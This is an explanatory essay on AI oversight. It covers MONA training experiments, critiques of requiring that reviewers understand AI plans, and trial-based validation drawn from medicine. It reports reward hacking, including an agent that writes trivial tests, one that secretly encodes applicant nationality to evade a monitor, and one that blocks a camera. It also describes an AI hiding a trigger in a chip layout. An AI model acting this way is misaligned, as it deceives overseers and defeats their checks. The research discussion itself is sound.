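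After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was exploiting the gap. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The tests were correct and the program passed them all, but the program could not sort. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that it had not written. The team ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

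The overseer's approval was a poor signal in this experiment because it ignored coverage. MONA still worked, because training did not reward the agent for writing easy tests in the first step that would help it in the second. Nobody had to recognise the easy tests as a problem, whereas a panel that only filtered finished work would have had to. This is an advantage of restricting what a system learns over vetting what it proposes.

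The setting was contrived, however. Gemini could already solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the team described it in the prompt as a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this subtly affected learning. No human judged anything during training, so the experiment also does not show how well people can supply the approval.

### Loans and nationality

The other language-model experiment used invented loan applications. Gemini first summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any discussion of the applicant's nationality. It then had to accept or reject the loan using only its summary. The team constructed the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality 100% of the time and the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignored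 nationality could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while one that used it could score 1.

The ordinarily trained agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality indirectly through the way it wrote the summaries. To confirm this, the team changed only the nationality stated in the application, and the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change. The pattern held over five random seeds.

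A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor's penalties did not teach the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. The team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still did not do so openly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. If so, developers can't prevent hidden reasoning just by leaving the monitor out of the training.

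In the same setting, the team tested approval that depends on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model, which was no longer learning, make a decision from each summary, and used the resulting score as the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, even though its own optimisation was still myopic. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, without telling anyone that the score came from something the overseer did not want.

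The overseer has to know both how well an action will do and why it will help. This is close to requiring that reviewers understand the reasons for a plan. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of overseers. The safest approves only actions that would help her finish the task herself, but this limits the agent to plans she could carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues from there, since people can usually judge plans they could not have written or carried out.

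### Blocking the camera

The remaining setting was a toy world, a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted it to push in one box, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. But the agent could use one box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes into the hole.

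The team varied how many steps ahead the training optimised. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent learned to push in a single box, but with a long horizon it learned to block the camera. When the team added noise to the approval to imitate a worse overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed at all, though at some horizons it still did the task as intended. The team also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed that behaviour, so it is unlikely that MONA works only because its agents never discover how to block the camera.

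In this world, the team calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. A real overseer has no such policy. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an independent preprint, Heath (2026) looked at what happens without one. He first checked the published contrast against the data that the DeepMind team had released, then replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to estimate whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking.

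| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also seldom completed the task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His runs were also small, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with roughly a million in the original, and mostly used a single random seed. They leave open whether MONA can be both safe and useful with an imperfect overseer.

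Farquhar and colleagues also report a setting that could not test MONA because there was no reward hacking to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to collude over who would win each one. The agents tried various ways of colluding but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

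MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which needs no preparation in the earlier step. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that it relies on two assumptions: that people can judge single actions more easily than long sequences, and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. Both assumptions become doubtful as steps get larger. If the planner writes all 100 grid measures at once, the whole set is a single step, and MONA gives no protection against a trick that links measure 12 to measure 80. The developers would have to reward the planner for pieces small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this could be a severe constraint for very capable systems.

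A commenter on the post objected that training would teach the agent to fool its judges with actions that look good but achieve nothing. One reply was that an overseer who mistakenly approves a click on the wrong link can approve going back at the next step, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. Another was that it's easier to fool people about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step. These replies are convincing for an agent that books restaurant tables, but less so for one that is much better at persuasion than its overseer is at judging.

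The restriction doesn't guarantee protection even against multi-step hacks. Each step of a harmful sequence might happen to look best to the overseer. Or an agent might have acquired its own goals and take a step that commits it to pursuing them later, even though training doesn't reward this. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah credit the concern largely to the researcher Richard Ngo's criticism of myopic training. They think the concern is reasonable but don't expect this to happen by default.

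The method may also make agents less capable. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary one, and that it would have great difficulty finding a move like Move 37. But it could still outperform human experts. They prove that if the approval term correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best next step at every point, while the expert sometimes picks a worse one. If the approval term correctly predicts how well a perfect agent would do, the MONA agent will be perfect too. The proofs assume error-free approval and optimisation, so they show what is possible without predicting how a real system would perform. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks the loss of capability would be far too large.

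Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training an agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect.

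## The case that the restriction gives up too much

Critics of the restriction mostly accept that it would prevent some harm. They object that a planner held to it might be of little use. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, makes the most pessimistic estimate. He imagines one team whose chief executive insists on the restriction and another that builds the most powerful AI it can, and asks how much more powerful the unrestricted AI would be. He thinks the gap could be infinite, in the sense that "this kind of AGI just plain can’t do anything of significance". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

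Byrnes is criticising the idea behind MONA, as one of MONA's developers confirmed. In the version Byrnes describes, the AI thinks in isolation before it proposes each step, and an auditor judges only some of the steps.

### An AI that cares only about the next audit

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine an employee who is convinced, each time she finishes an email, that the world will end just before she presses "Send". She believes her boss will then meet her at the gates of heaven, read the email, and decide whether sending it would have been the right thing to do. She doesn't care whether anyone receives it. Even lazy or corrupt employees care about that, because they know they will have to deal with the reply.

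Byrnes distinguishes her from an employee who wants the project to succeed but has to make every step clear to a boss, which he calls "annoying but probably doable". A planner that must explain its plans to the grid panel is more like the second employee. His largest estimates of what is lost therefore apply to a restriction on learning, and only some of his reasons apply to a panel that vetoes plans it doesn't understand.

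One reason is that the auditor lacks the context the AI has built up while working on the project. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel (reheating hardened steel to make it less brittle). This may be the right question, but to know that, the auditor would have to understand much of the design so far, as well as aerospace engineering and metallurgy.

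This AI has no goal of its own for the aeroplane, so only the auditor's judgement steers it towards useful questions. Byrnes concludes that she must be able to pick out the only question that advances the project from 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar ones, not just recognise that a question is sensible. He expects the project to go much worse than if she did it herself, unless each audit comes close to redoing the work.

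A panel with a veto has an easier job because it only has to check the planner's explanation. The planner may have learned from outcomes to design good aeroplanes, so it can choose the question itself and explain that the wrong temperature would weaken bolts near the engine. But training on outcomes may also have taught it the kind of reward hacking that MONA is meant to prevent.

However, audits can be long. Farquhar and colleagues would allow the overseer thousands of hours of research on a single action, and she can see what the agent has done so far, which gives her some of the missing context. Developers also need to audit only a small fraction of the steps. If a project has 10,000 steps and they audit 1% of them for 1,000 hours each, the audits take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's work. That is feasible for an airliner project. But a panel that must understand every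 step before anyone carries it out can't take a sample. At the same rate, it would need 5,000 years of work, so it would have to review most steps far more quickly.

### What the AI needs to find out

Byrnes's next example comes from a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. The AI reports that it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit on the intensity of certain laser pulses. It proposes spending $225 on the American safety standard for lasers to remove all doubt.

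The auditor can't tell whether the AI is unsure. It may already know the rule from other things it has read, and claim uncertainty because careful-sounding proposals score well. She can check whether she would be unsure herself, but that is a poor guide to what the AI knows. So training will favour purchases and experiments that look informative to her over those the AI needs. Byrnes considers this a severe handicap, because he thinks that getting things done depends largely on figuring things out, and that outsiders can see little of that process. He notes that the problem would go away if people could inspect the AI's internal activity well enough to see what it was unsure of.

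Even without such tools, the auditor could require the AI to say in advance what it would do with each possible answer. For example, it might use one laser if the limit is above a certain value and a weaker one otherwise. She could then see why the answer matters, even if she couldn't tell whether the AI already had it. At worst, the project would waste $225. This works less well early in a project, when good engineers often look into things without being able to say what they expect to find.

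Byrnes assumes that future AGI will learn roughly as he thinks the human brain does, by building a model of the world, planning with it, and learning from rewards which results are worth pursuing. He says his conclusions might not apply to AI built from language models. Writing in 2023, he also says the cost "might be zero or negative right now", because AI systems at the time weren't very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. By his own reasoning, the cost should rise as systems get better at both. He also worries that his complaints have good answers that he didn't try hard enough to find.

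### Move 37

The restriction also excludes actions that are good for reasons no person can see. Byrnes's example is a move in the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first game and played black in the second.

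On move 37 of that second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played in a largely open area on the right, on the fifth line from the edge and just beneath a single white stone. Go players had long avoided such placements at that stage of a game, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*, and professional commentators at first assumed it was a mistake. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quotes a Wired report that they "couldn’t even begin to evaluate the merits of the move".

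The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016) quotes the same report on the reaction of Fan Hui, the European champion, who was watching. He found the move odd at first, then kept calling it beautiful. "It's not a human move," he said. Lee told Google DeepMind that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, and that this move convinced him it was creative. Lee resigned the game, later saying he had never felt ahead in it, and lost the match four games to one.

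One of AlphaGo's neural networks, which had learned from expert games to predict people's moves, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000. The program used this estimate to decide which moves to explore, but it also estimated how likely each move was to win. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that move 37 must have scored very highly on winning to overcome such a low estimate. The one-in-10,000 estimate measures how rare the move was, not whether people could understand it. In the fourth game Lee won with move 78, which AlphaGo also put at one in 10,000, according to Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning*.

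AlphaGo had a human assistant who placed its stones on the board. Suppose a Go expert had done that job and been told to place only stones whose purpose he understood. He would have refused move 37. He could have looked through the sequences of moves AlphaGo had explored, but they wouldn't have shown him why its network rated the resulting positions highly. AlphaGo would have had to play its best ordinary move instead. It might have won anyway, so nobody knows how much the refusal would have reduced its chance of winning.

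The refusal would not have been justified for long, because players came to appreciate the move. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture credits AlphaGo's style with freeing human players from tradition. It is less clear how many of them could explain the move. In a forum post, *What was so great about Move 37?*, the writer offered $50, and perhaps $100, for a thorough written explanation and asked whether understanding the move required an extensive computer search.

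Move 37 therefore suggests that reviewers may later come to understand a plan they can't follow today, so refusing it may only delay its use. But people studied this move because AlphaGo had played it against a champion and won. If reviewers had rejected it, it would have been one discarded suggestion among many, and perhaps nobody would have looked at it again. For a rejection to be only a delay, reviewers would have to keep the plans they reject and pay people to study them.

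Byrnes grants that long audits with AI help would reduce this loss, but he doubts they would eliminate it. Farquhar and colleagues openly acknowledge that they give up incomprehensible plans that happen to be very good, and they think this is probably worthwhile when systems are far more capable than people. The agent could still work faster and on a larger scale than people, and it could propose new strategies as long as it explained why they would work.

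### Judgement that nobody can spell out

People also make good decisions for reasons they can't state. Suppose an operator with 30 years in the control room says a certain line should stay out of service tonight. When her colleagues ask why, she mentions the ice on the line last winter. They show her that the forecast is mild, but she still thinks the line should stay out. The ice was just the first reason she could put into words. Her judgement came from thousands of nights on the job, and it may be better than any argument her colleagues can make.

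Requiring a grid operator to justify every decision could do harm in three ways. It would encourage her to invent respectable reasons, which would make the written record misleading. If she took a power line out of service, her colleagues might refute one of those reasons and restore the line, even though her judgement never depended on that reason. And if she came to act only on what she could justify, she would run the grid worse, just as a Go master would play worse if he made only the moves that were easiest to explain to a beginner.

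The restriction affects the panel as well as the planner. The panel's most experienced member may have a well-founded dislike of measure 12 that she can't explain. If she has a veto, she can still block the plan, because the restriction requires reasons only for approving a plan. It therefore rules out good plans that experts favour but can't defend.

The objection is weaker than it looks for such plans. The panel needs a correct explanation of why the relay measure will work, but that explanation does not have to describe how the planner came up with the measure. Mathematicians often guess a result and prove it later, and nobody rejects the proof because the guess came first. The rule excludes only plans for which nobody, including the planner, can construct a correct explanation that the panel can follow.

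The operator could also give her colleagues reason to trust her judgement without explaining it, by telling them what experience it rests on and how often she has been right when she felt this way before. That evidence would be sensible to act on, but it would not meet the comprehension requirement, because her colleagues still would not understand why the line should stay out.

### Dividing the work

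Drexler's open agency was meant to keep the benefits of very capable AI by giving planning, criticism and execution to different systems. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares (2022) doubts that this can work, though he argues against an "Imaginary Eric" and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real Drexler. He argues that either the separate services "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", in which case they won't matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of making AI safe.

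Byrnes describes a similar dilemma within a single step. If developers let the AI think for hours in ways nobody can follow, it could be planning anything. If they allow only a little hidden thinking, he stops worrying about betrayal but doubts the AI can do much useful work.

Drexler could accept that the grid planner is far more intelligent than the panel, since his arrangement limits what each component may do, not how capable it is. Soares is right that this concentrates the danger in one place, but the panel examines that place. Whether that is enough depends on whether people can check what a much more intelligent system writes.

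### Plans that change everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks humans can't fully understand the plans that matter most to him. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about what he calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying every graphics processor, the kind of chip AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to illustrate how powerful the AI would have to be.

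He starts from the fact that people can't perform a pivotal act today. If an AI finds a way, it must know something about the world that they don't, at least that this series of actions leads to this result. People therefore can't predict all of the plan's effects from their own knowledge. An AI whose plans they could fully predict would be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked.

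He compares the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century who see the design of an air conditioner. They could examine every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know.

The argument is convincing against the strictest version of the comprehension requirement, in which reviewers must foresee all of a plan's effects, but less so against the version that requires them to understand the reasons for a plan. People may be able to check a fact that they could not have discovered themselves. Thirteenth-century reviewers knew that wet skin feels cold in the wind. Starting from that, a teacher with a few sealed tubes might have been able to explain the air conditioner to them, given enough time. A plan can also be new without relying on unknown laws. The relay measure, for example, uses physics that the grid engineers learned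 at university.

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) makes the general version of this reply, that checking a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every field of research and development. Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", though he says he is mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them. Joe Carlsmith is more selective in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks people have a decent record of evaluating work in sciences such as biology, physics and computer science, and a worse one in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future. On that record, people would probably be better at evaluating a plan to rebuild a power grid than a plan to reorganise the world's governments.

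Most of that record comes from work by people who wanted it to be correct. A reviewer can often judge an honest engineering report in a day but fail to detect fraud in another for years. Yudkowsky notes that people couldn't guarantee the safety of plans from an equally intelligent, unfriendly human who was trying to fool them. If the planner might be hostile, people's experience checking ordinary research is a poor guide to how well the panel will do.

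Yudkowsky thinks that carrying out powerful plans unchecked would probably kill everyone, and that the plans people can check are too weak to prevent that. Byrnes doesn't favour letting opaque plans through either, and would rather find ways to shape an AI's motives directly so that it doesn't want to do harm. These critics agree with supporters of the restriction that an untrusted planner is dangerous, but think the effort would be better spent on building a planner that people can trust.

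Christiano also rejects the idea that any single act has to be decisive. AI could reduce the danger gradually, by speeding up safety research or by demonstrating the risks convincingly. He expects systems to become useful for generating ideas, finding flaws in them and suggesting improvements well before they are catastrophically dangerous. If so, a restricted planner only has to do better than people would on their own, even if its plans fall far short of the best available.

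Suppose, as before, that the best grid programme the panel can understand is worth 8 billion dollars, and that the engineers could produce one worth 5 billion without AI. Leaving aside the cost of review, the country gains 3 billion by using the restricted planner, even if an unrestricted one could have offered more. Byrnes's pessimism would be justified only if the restricted planner's programme were worth about 5 billion or less. He expects this of an AI that learns only from audits, because he thinks the auditor would do better running the project herself. He doesn't predict it for a planner whose goal is the project's success and which has to explain its steps.

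## The case for accepting opaque solutions that pass trials

A third group would let people use a plan they don't understand once they have seen it work. The panel could then approve the relay measure without following the reasons for it, as long as trials at some of the substations showed that it worked and caused no harm. The panel would also depend less on the planner's word, because the evidence would come from the grid. Medicine has long relied on *validation*, which justifies using a solution through trials or formal checks instead of an understanding of why it works.

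### Medicines that nobody can fully explain

American drug law does not require anyone to understand how a drug works. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lists seven grounds on which the government must refuse a new drug, none of which is a failure to explain how it works. The grounds include inadequate safety tests, poor manufacturing methods, a misleading label, and a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its maker claims. Substantial evidence means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. The government must withdraw approval if later experience shows that the drug is unsafe, and can suspend it immediately if the danger is imminent.

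Understanding how a drug works can still make approval easier, because it can replace a second trial, though ordinarily not the first. The law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accept a single good trial if other evidence confirms it. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, count "mechanistic science" as one kind of confirmation. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes a draft that makes this combination central to planning for new drugs.

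Many familiar drugs came into use long before anyone could explain how they work, and some still lack a full explanation. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain points out in *Intellectual Debt* that the label of modafinil states that the mechanism by which it keeps people awake "is unknown". Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century. Researchers know that it inhibits several enzymes, but they have not settled which of these effects steadies mood. Paracetamol has several proposed mechanisms, and pharmacologists still disagree about how much each contributes to pain relief. Surgeons began using ether as a general anaesthetic in the 1840s. Scientists have since found receptors on nerve cells that many anaesthetics act on, but they can't yet fully explain how this makes a person unconscious.

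Explanations sometimes arrive in stages. Zittrain dates the explanation of aspirin to 1995, 98 years after its discovery, though the pharmacologist John Vane had worked out much of it in 1971. In the 1840s, people could see whether ether had made a patient unconscious without a theory of how it worked. A panel that applied the comprehension requirement to ether then would have left patients awake during surgery, and a strict one might still withhold it today.

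### Tested accuracy before explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used cases like these to argue that the value of an explanation depends on how well a field understands its subject. He was replying to doctors and researchers who wanted hospitals to avoid machine-learning systems whose diagnoses were accurate but unexplained. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because she has good models of nearly everything that affects it. Doctors know far less about the causes of disease, so an explanation that sounds right to them is often wrong.

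The record of drug development supports London. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, and about half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice".

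He wanted hospitals to use each system only for the task it was tested on, to compare it with standard care in trials that follow new patients, and to keep auditing it afterwards. He did not want them to trust a system just because it had a good score.

One of his own examples shows how hard it can be to define the task. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. A simpler model trained on the same data, whose rules people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. They died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using such predictions to decide who could go home would have put asthmatics in danger. The network might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody could see, so Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose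 weights people could read and correct.

London answered that a model which ranks asthmatics this way correctly predicts who dies under standard care. The mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care without testing it for that purpose. This is a fair reply, but somebody has to notice the difference between the two uses. The network's accuracy on past records did not reveal the problem. A trial that followed new patients could have revealed it, but only after some of them had come to harm, whereas people could find it in the simpler model by reading its rules.

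Others have defended explanations on different grounds. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* addresses the phrase "lethal prejudice" and argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one, which gives designers a reason to care about interpretability. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

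London's argument helps the third group less with the power grid than with medicine. Engineers understand generators and relays about as well as they understand bridges, and far better than doctors understand mood. A panel of specialists failing to work out what the relay measure is for is therefore a warning sign, while a psychiatrist's inability to explain lithium is not much of one, because she can't fully explain most of the alternatives either.

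### A good explanation and more deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is perhaps the best evidence that an explanation can't replace a trial. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives.

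Flecainide was approved in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, early safety data had linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, and researchers began the trial in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats prevented sudden death. The part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide had 1,498 patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that they had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

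After an average of ten months, the deaths were:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

In total, 8.3% of the patients on a drug died, compared with 3.5% of those on a placebo, as Journal Watch (1991) also reports. At the placebo group's rate, about 26 of the patients on a drug would have died, so the drugs probably killed around 37 people in the trial. The investigators stopped using both drugs in 1989. They continued with a third, moricizine, but also had to stop that trial early because more patients were dying on the drug.

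A panel of heart specialists could have passed almost any test of their understanding of the treatment. They could say what the two drugs did, why they should help, and what would happen if a patient stopped taking them. But their explanation was wrong, and nobody knew until the trial. The investigators' final report still could not explain why the two drugs had caused more deaths.

The trial worked because the investigators counted deaths. If they had counted extra heartbeats, the drugs would have looked like a success, because the trial included only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. A trial of the grid programme could go wrong in the same way if it counted the outage minutes that substations reported.

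Results without an explanation are also hard to apply to anyone outside the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the warning to many heart conditions that the trial never covered. Because they didn't know why the drugs killed patients in the trial, doctors could not work out which other patients were in the same danger.

### Treatments for one patient

Some treatments have too few patients for a trial, and for these the FDA has moved towards relying on explanations of how they work. In November 2025 two of its leaders, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, announced a "plausible mechanism pathway". BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals* reports that their example was Baby KJ, a child with a very rare genetic disorder called CPS1 deficiency. Doctors treated him with a gene-editing therapy that scientists had made for him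 alone, so a randomised trial was impossible.

The agency followed this with a non-binding draft, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a developer has to identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality, show that it is clearly connected to the disease, and target it or its immediate effects directly. The legal standard is still substantial evidence, but the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory explains in *New Frontier* that developers may be able to meet it with knowledge of the disease's biology, evidence that the drug reached its target, and comparisons with the disease's normal course.

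A second draft, from October 2026, combines understanding with trials. Once the FDA has approved a gene-editing product, its developer could usually add versions for other mutations based on laboratory tests, without another clinical trial, if they fall within limits set in advance. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) notes that this applies only where scientists understand how laboratory results relate to safety and effectiveness in patients. Otherwise the FDA expects clinical data.

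The heart drugs also had a plausible mechanism, so the FDA is taking a risk, but a smaller one. Scientists usually know that the mutation causes a single-gene disorder, whereas heart specialists knew only that extra beats and sudden death went together. The beats might have been a sign of damage instead of the cause of death. And if scientists are wrong about a therapy made for one child, only that child suffers, while doctors could have prescribed the heart drugs to a great many people.

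### Unexplained answers add up

In *Intellectual Debt*, which does not respond to London directly, Zittrain accepts that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, but he worries about what happens as unexplained answers accumulate. The title is his term for the gap between knowing what works and knowing why. Taking on this debt can be worthwhile, though the explanation sometimes comes late or never. He argues that machine learning will lead many other fields to find answers before explanations, as drug discovery does.

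His first concern is that people can't predict how an unexplained system will handle unusual situations, especially those created on purpose. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat in ways no person would notice, and Google's image-recognition system classified it as guacamole with high confidence. They also painted a model turtle that the system classified as a rifle from every angle. The system was excellent on ordinary photographs, so its record didn't reveal the weakness.

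Zittrain is also concerned about systems that are harmless alone but not together. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple formulas to price a used biology book. The first seller charged 99.83% of the second's price, and the second charged 127.059% of the first's. Since 0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268, every round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27%. When a biologist's student came across the book, the cheaper copy cost over $1.7 million. Both formulas were easy to understand, and anyone who had seen them together could have predicted that the prices would keep rising by multiplying the two percentages.

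When measures are opaque, people have to run them together to find out how they interact. Ten measures can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and 20 can form more than a million. Zittrain notes that people discover many harmful drug interactions only after the drugs are on the market.

He also fears that companies will settle for answers without explanations and keep their data secret, so the researchers most likely to find explanations won't see it. He proposes a "balance sheet" that records where society relies on answers it can't explain, and outside access to widely used algorithms and data. Researchers could then start with the riskiest cases.

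London's argument is about one system doing one tested task, and none of this refutes it. But trials do seem to become less reassuring with each opaque measure a government adopts. A panel could approve the relay measure after trials, record it as unexplained, and pay engineers to study it before allowing a second opaque measure on the same grid.

### Which plans people can put on trial

Trials can replace understanding only when there are many similar cases, so that results in some are evidence about the rest. A failure during the trial must do only limited harm, and people must be able to see the outcome soon enough to act on it. The solution must also behave the same way in ordinary use as in the trial. Volkswagen violated this condition by selling diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

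AI-designed products often meet these conditions, while plans for whole societies usually don't:

| What the AI proposes | Similar cases | Harm if one trial fails | Time until the outcome is visible | Same behaviour in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A molecule for a new drug | Thousands of patients | Injury or death of a patient | Weeks to years | Mostly, but other patients may differ from those in the trial |
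| A chip layout | Many simulations and test chips | A wasted batch | Hours to months | Usually, unless the layout hides a trigger |
| New relay settings | 400 substations on one grid | Usually a local outage | Until enough faults occur | Not once the coal plant closes |
| A one-time reform of a country's financial system | None | A national crisis | Perhaps decades | No, because banks adapt to the new rules |

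The relay measure is hard to test fully in a trial. A trial could show whether faster relays disconnect lines unnecessarily. But the planner recommended the change because the grid will be less stable after the coal plant closes, and a trial that ends before then can't show whether the new settings solve that problem. The panel could use a simulator instead, but it would then need reasons to believe the simulator is accurate.

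The government could try out parts of the financial reform, such as a new payment system in one city. But such a trial would provide little evidence of how the entire reform would perform in the next banking crisis, when every bank is under pressure at once.

### How many trials are enough

A record without accidents is weaker evidence than many people expect. Suppose a solution causes serious harm with probability *p* each time anyone uses it, and that the trials are independent. The probability of getting through *n* trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

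(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without harm, people can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, they need 300,000 trials without harm. If harm occurs once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need roughly 470,000 trials to reach the same confidence.

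A drug that causes no serious harm to 3,000 trial patients could still seriously harm one person in 1,000. If a million people then took it, 1,000 of them would be seriously harmed. This is one reason drug regulators need the power to withdraw approval.

In the earlier example, the panel could approve an opaque grid programme only if the probability of an exploit was below about 1%. Establishing this would take 300 clean trials, but the country has only one grid to rebuild. Counting each substation as a trial doesn't solve the problem, because the trials would not be independent. If the danger is that faster relays set off a chain of disconnections in a heatwave, running 400 substations through a cool summer would not test for it.

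The formula also assumes that chance decides which situations arise, so it does not protect people from a designer who intends harm. Suppose an AI system hides a trigger in a chip layout, so that the chip shuts down when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers. Engineers who tried a billion of them at random would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding the trigger. If the chip never shut down, they would conclude from the formula that the risk was below 3 in a billion. That would be true for random inputs, but anyone who knew the number could shut down the chip at will.

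### Proofs that a machine has checked

A formal proof can cover all 18 billion billion inputs without testing each one. A person or AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. Nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author. Unlike the computer in the 1976 four-colour proof, a proof checker can verify the entire argument.

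Language models often produce mathematical arguments that look convincing but are wrong. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al.) proposes having the models write formal proofs to address this. OpenAI did this for ten long-standing problems in August 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's Lean files contained no uses of "sorry", which marks an unproved step.

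A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant. By late November, only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

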